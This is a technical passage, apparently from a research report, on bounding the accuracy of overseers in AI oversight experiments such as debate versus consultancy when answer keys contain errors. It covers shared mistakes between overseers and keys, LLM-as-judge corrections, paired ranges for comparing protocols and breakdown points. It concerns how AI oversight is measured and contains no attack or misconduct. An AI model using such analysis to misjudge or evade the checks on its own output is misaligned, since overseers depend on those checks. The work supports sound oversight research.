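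The random pairing that Kenton and colleagues generally used makes the assumption easier to defend, though they do not make this argument. If 30 four-option questions have a wrong key, the right answer will be one of the two offered in about ten of them. An overseer who always picks the right answer when it is available, and splits evenly when both answers are false, is right on ten questions and picks the keyed answer on another ten, so g is exactly zero. A less capable overseer would match the key more often. For g to be negative, overseers would have to prefer the randomly drawn answer to the keyed one when both are false, which seems unlikely if the keyed answer looked right to whoever wrote the key.

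### When the key only rejects right answers

Some answer keys are incomplete, in that each keyed answer is right but the key marks another right answer as wrong, as with the two equivalent logic formulas in MMLU. Any answer from the overseer that matches such a key is right, so m is zero and A = S + c. Since c can be anything from zero to 10%, true accuracy lies between 80% and 90%. This case drops the earlier assumption that each question has exactly one right answer, and e now counts the questions on which the key marks a right answer as wrong.

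The assumption is credible when a key lists one wording of the answer and a program rejects every other wording. It is much less credible for multiple-choice benchmarks, where wrong marks can far outnumber omissions, as they did in the *Jais 3* audit. An analyst can also allow for a mixture of the two. If five of the ten points of key error were wrong marks and five were omissions, the range would run from 75% to 90%, because only the wrong marks can give an overseer undeserved credit.

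This assumption is easy to misapply to yes-or-no verdicts. A key that marks a sound solution as flawed does reject something right, but an overseer who makes the same mistake gets credit for it. The score is then no longer a lower limit, as the BinaxNOW example showed.

### When the mistakes are independent

Suppose instead that whether the overseer is right has nothing to do with whether the key is wrong. The overseer's accuracy is then A on both kinds of question. With two options, the overseer matches a right key by being right and a wrong key by being wrong, so

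80% = 90% × A + 10% × (1 − A).

Solving this gives A = 87.5%, and in general A = (S − e)/(1 − 2e). True accuracy is higher than the score because, in every 100 questions, the overseer loses 8.75 points on right answers that the key marks wrong and gains only 1.25 by repeating the key's mistakes.

With four options, an overseer who errs on a wrongly keyed question may choose an answer that is neither correct nor the one in the key. If all of these wrong verdicts match the key, A is 87.5%, as before. If none do, the last term is zero and A is 80/90, or 88.9%. If they are spread evenly over the three wrong options, A is 88.5%.

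This is a special case of what Horowitz and Manski call contaminated sampling, in which errors in the records occur independently of the true values. If λ is the maximum error rate, their bound under that assumption runs from (S − λ)/(1 − λ) to S/(1 − λ), which is 77.8% to 88.9% here. If 10 of every 100 answers in the key are wrong, between 70 and 80 of the 80 matches fall on the 90 correctly keyed questions. The overseer is therefore right on between 70/90 and 80/90 of those questions, and under independence the same accuracy applies to the other ten.

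The upper end is the same as in the four-option case, but the lower end is 77.8%, almost ten points below 87.5%. At 77.8%, the overseer would have to match all ten wrong answers and so be wrong on all ten, whereas independence requires the overseer to be right on nearly eight of them. Horowitz and Manski cannot rule out 77.8% because their erroneous records, like the imputed incomes, may happen to be correct.

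Medical statisticians have assumed independence since the 1960s because, together with known error rates for the reference test, it gives a single value for the new test's accuracy. Obradović cites several later studies that found the assumption untenable for tests that rely on the same sample or measure the same thing. It is similarly weak in oversight experiments. Copying slips probably occur regardless of a question's difficulty, but people who write keys make most of their other mistakes on hard or ambiguous questions, where overseers struggle too. With random pairing, independence is impossible at this score, because the overseer would need to be right on most of the wrongly keyed questions but can be right on only about a third.

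A weaker assumption is that overseers are no more accurate on wrongly keyed questions than on the others. This gives a range of 70% to 87.5% with two options, or 70% to 88.9% with four. It is easier to defend than independence or a tendency to repeat the key's mistakes, because it requires only that a wrong key is not a sign of an easy question. Obradović cites Thibodeau's 1981 argument that the errors of medical tests are rarely negatively related. However, the assumption narrows the range very little.

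Shared mistakes do not always make a score too high. Suppose 10% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, and an overseer is right on 84.4% of correctly keyed questions but only 60% of wrongly keyed ones. The overseer errs far more often where the key is wrong, yet its score of 80% is below its true accuracy of 82%. With two options, the score overstates accuracy only if the overseer is wrong on more than half of the wrongly keyed questions. Valenstein reached a similar conclusion about medical tests in 1990, finding that highly correlated errors make a test look better than it is, while slightly correlated errors can bias the result in either direction.

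| Assumption, with S = 80% and e = 10% | Key gain | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | 70% to 90% |
| No more accurate where the key is wrong (two options) | −0.75 to 1 | 70% to 87.5% |
| Repeats the key's mistakes at least as often as being right | 0 to 1 | 70% to 80% |
| Key only rejects right answers | −1 to 0 | 80% to 90% |
| Being right is independent of the key being wrong, two options | −0.75 | 87.5% |
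| Being right is independent of the key being wrong, four options | −0.89 to −0.75 | 87.5% to 88.9% |

An analyst who assumes that overseers tend to repeat the key's mistakes will report an accuracy of at most 80%, while one who assumes independence will report at least 87.5%. Both assumptions fit the same score and key error rate, so collecting more questions would not favor either. The gap is wider for the overseer who checks 200 solutions, where independence implies a sensitivity and specificity of 100% and the tendency to wrongly agree puts both at 90% or less. In both cases the result depends on the assumption, and someone would have to re-check part of the key to learn how overseers behaved where it was wrong.

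### Language models that share mistakes

Researchers without a trusted key sometimes ask several language models to label the same items and hope that the models' errors cancel out. Chen and colleagues study what can be inferred from such labels about the share of items that are truly positive. This share differs from an overseer's accuracy, but shared mistakes make both hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues reject the assumption that models err independently, because models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods, and developers often train one model on another's outputs.

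Chen and colleagues' data on toxic language support this decision. Three models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 (all long superseded), labelled 1,000 responses for which experts had settled the true labels. The models missed 20.5%, 33.8% and 65.5% of the toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed the same toxic response about 4.5% of the time, but they did so 14.2% of the time. They also unanimously flagged 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, against about 0.3% under independence. Chen and colleagues report the observed shares and the individual error rates, but not the figures under independence, which come from multiplying those error rates. Newer models may share more or fewer of their errors.

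A natural replacement for independence is to assume that models flag toxic items at least as often as harmless ones. Chen and colleagues prove that this assumption does not narrow the 0% to 100% range that the labels alone allow for the share of toxic items. The proof relies on "at least", which allows for models that flag both kinds of item equally often. Such models' answers carry no information about the truth, so any share of toxic items fits any set of answers. Several ordering assumptions that sound stronger fail for the same reason. Even with more data, a 95% confidence interval that is valid under assumptions this weak must cover the whole range at least nine times in ten.

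Assuming a tendency to wrongly agree also specifies only an order, but it narrows an overseer's range because the key's error rate is already known to be 10%, which rules out a useless key.

To get an informative range, Chen and colleagues add minimum accuracy rates from outside the main data, which they call calibration. Let w be the share of items that a model flags, a the minimum share of truly positive items that it flags, and b the minimum share of truly negative items that it leaves alone. The share of positive items θ then satisfies

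(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a.

GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses as toxic. The bounds assume that it flagged at least a = 79.5% of the toxic responses and left at least b = 87.1% of the harmless ones unflagged. The upper bound comes from the case where every flagged response was toxic, which means at most 56.2/79.5 = 70.7% of the responses are toxic. The lower bound comes from the case where every unflagged response was harmless. At most 43.8/87.1 = 50.3% of the responses are then harmless, so at least 49.7% are toxic. The experts put the true share at 65.0%.

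The other two models were less accurate and did not narrow this range. Because the accuracy rates came from the same 1,000 responses as the flags, Chen and colleagues repeat the calculation with cautious lower limits on each rate, and the range widens to 46.8% to 74.4%. They also find that, even with the original rates, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1% if the researcher had recorded only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones. An experimenter who plans to analyze key errors later should therefore keep every overseer's verdict on every question.

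### Single estimates as an alternative

All of these ranges can seem too wide. A researcher can do little with an estimate that an overseer's accuracy is between 70% and 90%, and several methods offer a single number instead.

Latent-class models are the oldest of these methods in this setting, dating to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on raters without a known truth. They become more defensible as sources are added. With four sources and two possible answers, the data supply 15 independent numbers to estimate nine unknowns, leaving six spare, whereas a three-source model has none. The analyst can use the spare numbers to test whether the sources err independently or to estimate how strongly particular sources depend on each other.

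A three-source latent-class model can fail badly on the toxicity data. Chen and colleagues do not fit one, but the shares they report for each pattern of answers are enough to fit it. Without the experts' labels and with independence assumed, the model estimates that about 51% of the responses are toxic, when the true share is 65%. It also estimates GPT-4's sensitivity at about 97%, when the true figure is 79.5%. Most of the gap comes from toxic responses that all three models missed, which the latent-class model largely classifies as harmless. The calibrated range for the toxic share, 49.7% to 70.7%, is much less precise but contains the true value.

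A second method corrects a judge's score using its measured error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of correct responses with the formula Obradović uses for the true share of positive cases, but with the judge model replacing the reference test. Applied to GPT-4's toxicity labels, the formula gives 65.0%. This has to match the share in people's labels because the error rates come from the same responses, but it shows what is gained by knowing the exact rates instead of only the minimum rates used for the calibrated bounds. The method doesn't require models to make independent errors, since the judge's error rates are measured directly against people's labels. However, it treats those labels as the truth.

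If the human labels contain errors, the measured rates describe the judge's agreement with people, not its accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst can still recover the judge's true error rates if the error rates of the human labels are known and the judge and the people err independently given the truth. When the people's reliability is unknown and each response has only one label, the data generally don't determine a unique value for the judge's accuracy. An experimenter who replaces the answer key with human labels therefore still needs an assumption about shared mistakes.

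Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer a compromise between an unconstrained estimate and a range. They use a few responses labelled by both people and a judge model, and many labelled only by the judge. They estimate the share of failures and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the data most probable (maximum likelihood) while keeping the error rates within limits set from the responses that people labelled. The limits rule out the implausible error rates that an unconstrained estimate can produce when people have labelled few responses. The mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that handles responses separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared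 with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

These advantages matter to someone who trusts the human labels and needs a single estimate, but wrong limits can make that estimate worse. Shen and colleagues prove that if the analyst fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how much data is collected, while the benefit from reduced variation shrinks. Past some sample size, the constrained estimate is worse than the unconstrained one. The size of the bias also depends on which rate is wrong. If only 10% of responses are failures, a mistake in the assumed false positive rate causes nine times as much bias as an equal mistake in the assumed true positive rate. Shen and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, treat human labels as correct, so their method as it stands does not address errors in an answer key.

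The width of a range is a weak reason to replace it with a single estimate whose precision comes from an unchecked assumption. In the case with a score of 80%, assuming independence reduces a range of 70% to 90% to a single estimate of 87.5%, which is at least 7.5 points too high if overseers tend to repeat the key's mistakes. An analyst who believes the assumption can still report 87.5%, as long as the range appears beside it so that readers can see how much the assumption contributed.

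In a second study of the BinaxNOW antigen test, Obradović obtained ranges as narrow as 0.7 percentage points for sensitivity and 0.3 for specificity under assumptions he considers plausible. A range is narrow when the reference has few errors or when the analyst knows their direction, and researchers who build answer keys have some control over both.

### When no value fits

Sometimes no value is consistent with all the assumptions, so the range is empty. The assumptions then cannot all be true of these data, and the analyst has to give up at least one.

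For an overseer who scores 97% against a key with exactly 10% wrong answers, the two-option formula for independent mistakes gives an accuracy of 87/80, or about 109%, which is impossible. The four-option version also fails, because even a perfect overseer would score only 90% against this key. To score 97%, the overseer must have repeated at least 70% of the key's mistakes, so g is at least 0.4. The tendency to wrongly agree therefore follows from the data, and the analyst doesn't have to assume it.

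The error rates assumed for a key can also be inconsistent with the data. Suppose an analyst assumes that a key has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but the key marks only 5% of solutions as correct. Even if every solution were flawed, a key with 90% specificity would mark 10% of them as correct. The formula for the share of truly correct solutions gives −6%, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong.

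Calibrated bounds from two models can contradict each other. If one model flags 36% of items and is assumed to catch at least 90% of the positive ones, no more than 40% of items can be positive. If another flags 60% and is assumed to leave at least 90% of the negative ones unflagged, at least 56% must be positive. One of the models is therefore less accurate than the analyst assumed. Chen and colleagues suggest using such contradictions to detect that a set of models has become unreliable on new material. A small sample can produce a contradiction by chance, so they first calculate the smallest change to the observed shares that would make them consistent with the assumptions. They reject the assumptions only if sampling noise could not explain a change that large.

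A non-empty range is only weak evidence for the assumptions behind it. If 10% of the key is wrong, assuming that the overseer's errors are independent of the key's gives an accuracy above 100% only when the overseer scores above 90%. An overseer who scores 80% could have repeated every one of the key's mistakes, and the calculated accuracy would still be possible.

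## The range for the difference between two protocols

Most oversight experiments compare protocols. The claim that debate beats consultancy concerns the difference between two true accuracies, and one wrong key answer can affect both. Let S₁, A₁ and g₁ be the score, true accuracy and key gain under protocol 1, and S₂, A₂ and g₂ the same figures under protocol 2. If both protocols answer the same questions, they face the same wrong key answers and therefore share one error rate e. Subtracting A₂ = S₂ − e·g₂ from A₁ = S₁ − e·g₁ gives

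A₁ − A₂ = (S₁ − S₂) − e·(g₁ − g₂).

Suppose again that 20 of the 200 key answers in the invented experiment are wrong and that g₁ = 0.35. Suppose also that under protocol 2 the overseer repeated eight of the key's mistakes and was right on nine of the other wrongly keyed questions, so g₂ = −0.05. The scores differ by ten points, but the true difference is 10% − 10% × 0.40 = 6%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the overseer gave 153 correct verdicts under protocol 1 and 140 − 8 + 9 = 141 under protocol 2.

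When the two key gains are equal, the last term is zero and the observed difference equals the true difference. If protocol 2 also had a key gain of 0.35, the true accuracies would be 76.5% and 66.5%, both below the scores but still ten points apart. The gains can be equal even if the overseers make different mistakes. An overseer who repeats 10 of the key's errors and correctly answers 3 other questions the key gets wrong has the same gain as one who repeats 12 and correctly answers 5.

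If nothing is known about the gains, the difference between the protocols is less certain than either accuracy alone. Each gain can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so g₁ − g₂ can be anywhere from −2 to 2. With a key error rate of 10%, a measured difference of 10 points can then be off by up to 20 points in either direction, which gives a range of −10 to +30 points. If overseers under both protocols tend to repeat the key's mistakes, both gains are at least zero, so g₁ − g₂ is between −1 and 1 and the range narrows to 0 to 20 points.

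### Why the key gains differ

Errors in a key can affect two protocols at the same rate without changing their scores by the same amount, so they may not cancel out as researchers often hope. If the overseers' mistakes are independent of the key's and each question has two options, the key marks the same share of each overseer's correct verdicts as wrong. The more accurate overseer has more correct verdicts, so more of them are marked wrong and its key gain is lower. With 10% key error, the independence formula turns scores of 80% and 70% into accuracies of 87.5% and 75%, so the true difference is 12.5 points rather than ten.

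Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the same relation for a language model that grades the answers of two other models. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the observed difference is J times the true one, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A two-option key with 10% independent errors has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so J is 0.8, and an observed difference of 10 again implies a true difference of 10/0.8 = 12.5. Such errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as J is positive.

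Unequal error rates can reverse the sign of the measured difference. Fiedler compared two small, older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but two judge models scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen because they graded Qwen's answers far more reliably. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from a single shared set of labelled answers moved the estimates further from the truth, to −33.0 and −21.8 points. These judges were much less reliable than most answer keys, with J below 0.2 for Gemma's answers, so a decent key is unlikely to produce an error this large, though unequal error rates could still distort the comparison.

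The most likely cause of unequal gains is probably an AI assistant that has learned the answer key's mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a model whose training and test labels come from the same generator and so contain the same kind of error. An independent labeller, a model from a different family, disagreed with the test labels on 37 of 1,065 items, or 3.5%. Some of those disagreements must be the labeller's mistakes, but they tend to involve pairs of labels that are easy to confuse, and a model can learn a regular confusion more easily than a random error. The paper estimates that 3.5% of such confusions in the training labels would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same share of random errors.

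If protocol 1 gives the overseer an assistant trained this way and protocol 2 provides no assistant, g₁ could be close to one while g₂ is near zero. If 10% of the key is wrong, this difference alone would give protocol 1 a lead of about ten points.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) provides an older example from image classification. The researchers removed correctly labelled images from test sets at random, which increased the share of mislabelled ones, and scored models on both the original and the corrected labels. As that share grew, more powerful models were no longer reliably better than simpler ones on the corrected labels. If the key gains had been equal, the gaps between models would have been the same on both sets of labels at every share, so the gains must have differed between models. However, the researchers raised the share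 of errors deliberately, and a smaller share would distort the comparison less.

### The range when both protocols answer the same questions

The identity allows any pair of gains, but the recorded verdicts rule out some pairs. In the table, each question counts as +1 if only protocol 1 is right, −1 if only protocol 2 is right, and 0 otherwise.

| Verdicts compared with the key | Questions | Value if the key is right | Value if the key is wrong | Largest shift |
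|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only protocol 1 matches | 40 | +1 | 0 or −1 | −2 |
| Only protocol 2 matches | 20 | −1 | 0 or +1 | +2 |
| Neither matches, four options | 20 | 0 | −1, 0 or +1 | 1 either way |
| Neither matches, two options | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both overseers match a wrong key, both are wrong, and correcting the key doesn't change the difference between the protocols. If only protocol 1's overseer matches it, the correction takes a point from protocol 1 and may give one to protocol 2, which would shift the difference by two. If neither matches, one overseer may have chosen the right answer and the other a third option, which would shift the difference by one. That can't happen with only two options, because both overseers must have chosen the same unkeyed answer.

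To find the ends of the range, the analyst places the wrong key answers where they change the difference most. With a ceiling of 10%, up to 20 key answers are wrong. If all 20 fall on questions that only protocol 1 matched, and protocol 2 was right on each, the lead of 20 questions becomes a deficit of 20, or −10 points. If all 20 fall on questions that only protocol 2 matched, and protocol 1 was right on each, the lead grows to 60 questions, or +30 points. The identity gave the same two ends.

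At a 15% error rate, the range starts to depend on the verdicts, because 30 key answers can be wrong but only 20 questions allow an upward shift of two. With four options, the other ten errors can fall on questions that neither protocol matched, and each adds one question to the lead. The lead can then reach 20 + 40 + 10 = 70 questions, or 35 points. With two options, those ten errors add nothing, and the upper end stays at 30 points.

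Computing a separate range for each protocol instead, and subtracting the low end of protocol 2's range from the high end of protocol 1's, would give 95% − 55% = 40 points. For the difference to be that large, protocol 2 would have to match the key and protocol 1 would have to be right on all 30 wrongly keyed questions. This is impossible because there are only 20 questions on which protocol 2 matched the key and protocol 1 did not.

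| Ceiling on key error | Separate ranges subtracted | Paired, four options | Paired, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 to 30 | −10 to 30 | −10 to 30 |
| 15% | −20 to 40 | −20 to 35 | −20 to 30 |
| 25% | −40 to 55 | −35 to 40 | −30 to 30 |

For the general formula, let u be the share of questions that only protocol 1 matches and v the share that only protocol 2 matches. With more than two options and a ceiling L,

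upper end = (S₁ − S₂) + min(L, v) + min(L, 1 − S₁),

lower end = (S₁ − S₂) − min(L, u) − min(L, 1 − S₂).

The last term of the upper end is the most that protocol 1 can gain, since it can gain only on questions where it disagreed with the key. The middle term is the most that protocol 2 can lose on questions where protocol 1 does not also lose. With two answer options, the upper end is (S₁ − S₂) + 2·min(L, v) and the lower end is (S₁ − S₂) − 2·min(L, u).

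Both ranges are sharp, because some placement of the wrong key answers reaches each end. With four options, the lead can also be any whole number of questions in between. With two options, each wrong key answer moves the lead by two questions or not at all, so only every second whole number is possible. For the error rates in the table, the ranges are the same whether the rate is exact or a ceiling, because any surplus errors can fall on the 120 questions that both protocols matched, where they don't affect the lead.

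The two accuracies can never differ by more than the share of questions on which the overseers gave different answers, however many errors the key contains. This limit is tightest when the two protocols usually lead to the same answer. Suppose that, on 200 two-option questions, both protocols match the key on 150, only protocol 1 matches on 8, only protocol 2 on 2, and neither on 40. Protocol 1 leads by three points. With 10% key error, subtracting the protocols' separate accuracy ranges gives a difference of −17 to 23 points. The paired range is only −5 to 5, because the answers differ on just 10 questions, and it would be no wider if half the key were wrong.

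Random pairing, which Kenton and colleagues generally used, makes the estimate of each protocol's accuracy worse but the comparison between protocols a little more reliable. Under random pairing, about two in three wrongly keyed questions offer no right answer, and each of these can shift the difference by at most one question. If the invented experiment had used random pairing, 20 wrong key answers could shift the lead by about 27 questions instead of 40, and the range would be roughly −3 to 23 points.

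When an experiment collects several verdicts per question under each protocol, the same reasoning applies to the share of overseers who match the key. If three of four overseers match the key on a two-option question with debate, and one of four with consultancy, the question adds half a point to debate if the key is right and half a point to consultancy if the key is wrong. A question with equal shares adds nothing to either protocol, whether the key is right or wrong.

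### When the protocols see different questions

When each protocol has its own sample of questions, as in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, each wrong key answer affects only one protocol, but the two samples can have different error rates e₁ and e₂, so

A₁ − A₂ = (S₁ − S₂) − (e₁·g₁ − e₂·g₂).

Equal gains no longer guarantee a correct difference. If both gains are 0.5, but the key is wrong on 5% of questions in the first sample and 15% in the second, a measured lead of ten points understates the true lead by five. Assigning questions to protocols at random makes the two error rates equal on average, but in samples of 100 they could easily differ by a few points.

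If the two protocols answered different questions, every error in one sample could have lowered the score while every error in the other raised it. The range for the difference therefore comes from subtracting the separate ranges, which gives −20 to 40 points with a ceiling of 15% in each sample. The same range applies if both protocols answered the same questions but the experimenter published only the two scores. The number of questions that both matched could then be as low as 100, which would leave 40 that only protocol 2 matched, and all 30 errors could be among those 40. Publishing the four counts takes no extra work and lowers the upper end to 35 points.

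A similar problem arises in medical trials when each patient receives one treatment and the outcome is recorded with error. Finkelstein and colleagues applied their linear programs to a simulated trial of this kind. Randomization alone did not restrict the treatment's average effect. They could rule out an average effect of zero only by adding assumptions, including that the treatment never makes anyone's true outcome worse.

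The equivalent assumption for oversight is that protocol 1 never turns a right verdict into a wrong one, which is hard to believe of debate or any other protocol that relies on persuasion. In the invented experiment, it would mean that the key is wrong on all 20 questions that only protocol 2 matched. A 10% ceiling is just high enough to allow this, and the true difference would then be between 20 and 30 points. This assumption is so strong that it largely determines the result of the comparison in advance.

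### Re-checking only the questions answered differently

If two overseers give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the correct answer is. The question therefore adds nothing to the difference between them, and it doesn't need re-checking to learn which protocol is more accurate. This also holds for ambiguous questions and questions with several right options, provided the analyst applies the same ruling to both overseers.

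In the invented experiment, the protocols gave different answers on the 60 questions where only one of them matched the key. On the 20 questions where neither did, the recorded verdicts show whether they picked the same unkeyed option or different ones. A re-check has to cover every question where the answers differ, which is between 60 and 80 of the 200. If each question has only two options, the number is always 60, because protocols that both miss the key must have picked the same option.

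If the re-check itself is reliable, it fixes the true difference exactly, without any assumption about the error rate in the rest of the key. Suppose it covers all 80 questions:

- Of the 40 that only protocol 1 matched, ten have a wrong key, and protocol 2 was right on eight of those. The net contribution is 30 − 8 = 22.
- Of the 20 that only protocol 2 matched, two have a wrong key, and protocol 1 was right on both. The net contribution is 2 − 18 = −16.
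- Of the 20 that neither matched, the key is wrong on four. Protocol 1 was right on one of those and protocol 2 on the other three, for a net −2.

The true lead is then four questions, or two points instead of ten. The accuracies themselves remain uncertain because nobody has checked the 120 questions on which both protocols matched the key. Each wrong key answer among them would lower both accuracies by half a point.

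An experimenter who can't re-check all 80 questions should start with the 60 that only one protocol matched, since each of those can shift the difference by two questions. The other 20 can move it by ten points at most. When the protocols were tested on different questions, determining the difference exactly requires re-checking every question in both samples. A later discussion of audits covers how to choose and check a smaller sample.

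*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) states the principle for two classifiers whose test items have no labels yet: when their accuracy is compared, the labels of items on which they agree cancel out. The paper also shows that this fails for F1, a common measure for yes-or-no tasks that combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases found.

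Their counterexample has ten items and also applies to two overseers who approve or reject solutions. Both approve three of the ten and reject four, and only the first approves the other three. A re-check finds that one of those three is correct, so the second overseer is right on two of the disputed solutions and the first on one. The second is therefore more accurate by ten points, regardless of which of the other seven solutions are correct. Suppose three of those seven are correct. If they are the three that both approved, the F1 scores are 0.80 for the first overseer and 0.86 for the second. If they are among the four that both rejected, the first overseer scores higher, with 0.20 against 0. An experimenter who plans to re-check only disputed questions should therefore compare protocols by accuracy.

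Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also measured how much an analyst loses by treating the two systems separately. In 28 held-out test settings, they computed bounds on the F1 difference, assuming that someone had labelled every disputed item. The joint calculation was enough to pick a model within 0.01 of the better one in 79.46% of comparisons, while subtracting two separate ranges was enough in only 6.57%. These percentages do not transfer to oversight experiments, because the labels were missing rather than wrong and F1 is harder to bound than accuracy. The gap arises because separate ranges let the same unknown label take one value for the first system and another for the second, which is also a problem in oversight experiments.

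### Human adjudication of two AI judges

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) did a re-check of this kind in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They compared JEV, an inexpensive commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, with GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive reasoning model. Both models judged the same items and were scored against the same labels, so the arithmetic is identical, although this was not an oversight experiment because neither model had help from a protocol.

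The re-check used 990 items from three benchmarks, all of them two-option tasks. In RewardBench and JudgeBench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and in HaluEval it decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. A member of the research team reviewed all 163 items on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, plus 20 controls on which both judges agreed with it. The reviewer saw the responses in shuffled order, without the labels or the judges' verdicts.

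| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 400 | 350 | 240 |
| Only one judge matches the label | 29 | 69 | 10 |
| Neither judge matches the label | 14 | 15 | 26 |
| JEV minus GPT-6, original labels | −1.3 points | −14.6 points | +0.8 points |
| JEV minus GPT-6, after adjudication | −3.0 points | −16.0 points | −2.5 points |

The adjudication moved the difference towards GPT-6 by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 3.3 points on HaluEval, where JEV's small lead became a deficit. On JudgeBench, where the gap was already large, the shift was 1.4 points. Only the 108 items in the first category could affect these figures because, as Li and colleagues note, an item on which both judges gave the same answer contributes zero to the difference under any label.

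HaluEval shows that errors in the answer key can affect accuracies and the difference between them very differently. The key marked both judges wrong on 26 items, and the reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. Those 24 corrections raised both accuracies by ten points and did not change the difference. When the disputed items were corrected too, JEV rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6 from 86.7% to 98.3%, so JEV's lead of 0.8 points became a lead of 2.5 points for GPT-6.

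One could have predicted this from the paired range. The reviewers replaced 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels, or 11.7%. If at most that share of the answer key is wrong, subtracting the separate ranges gives a difference between −22.5 and +24.2 points. The paired range is −4.2 to +4.2 points, because the judges disagreed on only ten items. Li and colleagues do not report either range, but both can be calculated from their counts.

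The adjudicated figures also depend on how the analyst counts items the reviewers could not decide. Seven of the 29 disputed RewardBench items and 11 of the 69 on JudgeBench ended with no winner, and Li and colleagues counted each as zero. The paper does not calculate the alternatives, but awarding all of these items to one judge or the other gives a difference between −4.8 and −1.3 points on RewardBench and between −19.1 and −12.9 on JudgeBench. GPT-6 stays ahead throughout both ranges. HaluEval had no undecided disputes.

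The reliability of the review is a bigger concern. The protocol called for a second human reviewer, but a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, made the second pass instead. One of the paper's authors then settled the 39 items on which the two passes differed, after seeing the aggregate results. Nobody would have caught a mistake that the reviewer and the model both made. On RewardBench, the two agreed only 58% of the time, so the 1.7-point shift depends on judgements that another careful reader might not share.

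The shifts are also about as large as the effect of choosing different items. On RewardBench, the difference was 0.0 points on the full sample of 1,500 pairs and −1.3 on the adjudicated subset. On HaluEval, it was −1.1 points on the full sample of 3,000 answers and +0.8 on the adjudicated subset. The full-sample figures use the original labels.

Li and colleagues call the corrected accuracies "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". That caution is right for the accuracies, because the reviewers saw only 20 of the 827 items on which both judges matched the label, and any mislabeled items among the other 807 still count as correct for both judges. The differences between the accuracies don't have this problem, because the review covered every item that could change them.

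## How much key error would overturn a finding

A researcher who finds that debate beats consultancy by ten points often cannot justify any particular upper limit on the answer key's error rate. The researcher can still calculate the tipping point, which is the smallest key error rate at which the data no longer support the conclusion. Readers can then compare the tipping point with the error rate they find believable for that key.

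The amount of key error needed to overturn a finding depends on the finding. An overseer who scores 80% has a true accuracy of at least 80% minus the key error rate. The claim that this overseer is right more than half of the time therefore holds at any error rate below 30%, but the claim that the overseer is right more than three-quarters of the time is guaranteed only below 5%.

Horowitz and Manski use a similar term, "identification breakdown point", for a different error rate, the one at which the data stop limiting a quantity in one direction. For a score of 80%, the upper end of the range reaches 100% at an error rate of 20%, and at that rate or above the data cannot rule out any higher accuracy. The lower end reaches zero only at an error rate of 80%. Conclusions usually fail at much lower error rates. In the invented experiment, the claim that protocol 1 is more accurate fails at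 5%, when the data still limit the difference to between 0 and 20 points.

### The worst case for a lead

Let d be the observed lead, S₁ − S₂. The true difference is d − e·(g₁ − g₂), and two key gains can differ by at most 2. The lead can therefore shrink to d − 2e, which is zero when

e = d/2.

Errors in 5% of the answer key can erase a ten-point lead. In the invented experiment, protocol 1 matches the key on 160 of 200 questions and protocol 2 matches it on 140. Correcting the key on a question that only protocol 1 matched can reduce the lead by two questions. Ten such corrections would leave both protocols with 150, and an eleventh would put protocol 2 ahead.

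With one verdict per question, there are always enough questions that only protocol 1 matched for key errors to erase its lead, because they outnumber those that only protocol 2 matched by exactly the size of the lead. A reader can therefore calculate the worst case from the two published scores, without the four counts that the full range requires. Stronger claims have lower tipping points. For the claim that protocol 1 leads by at least five points, the tipping point is 2.5%.

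The design of the experiment can raise the tipping point. With the random pairing that Kenton and colleagues generally used, each wrong key answer removes at most 4/3 of a question from the lead on average, because both debaters often defend false answers. Erasing the lead would then take 15 wrong answers, or 7.5% of the key, instead of ten.

When the protocols answer different questions, a lead of d can vanish once the error rates of the two answer keys add up to d. A 10-point lead, for example, could vanish if 5% of the answers in each key are wrong, or if 10% are wrong in one and none in the other.

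### The breakdown frontier

An obvious objection is that the worst case is far-fetched. It requires protocol 1's overseers to repeat every mistake in the key and protocol 2's overseers to be right on every one of those questions. Someone who rejects that scenario still has to say what the difference in key gain might be, and the tipping point then follows from

e·(g₁ − g₂) = d.

Each point on this curve, the breakdown frontier, pairs a key error rate with a difference in key gain that together exactly cancel the lead. With two answer options, the difference in key gain is twice the difference in the overseers' repeat rates. An overseer's repeat rate is the share of the key's mistakes that it repeats.

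| Difference in key gain | Example repeat rates, protocols 1 and 2 | Key error rate that cancels a ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% and 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% and 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% and 35% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% and 70% | 50% |
| 0 or less | Equal, or lower for protocol 1 | None |

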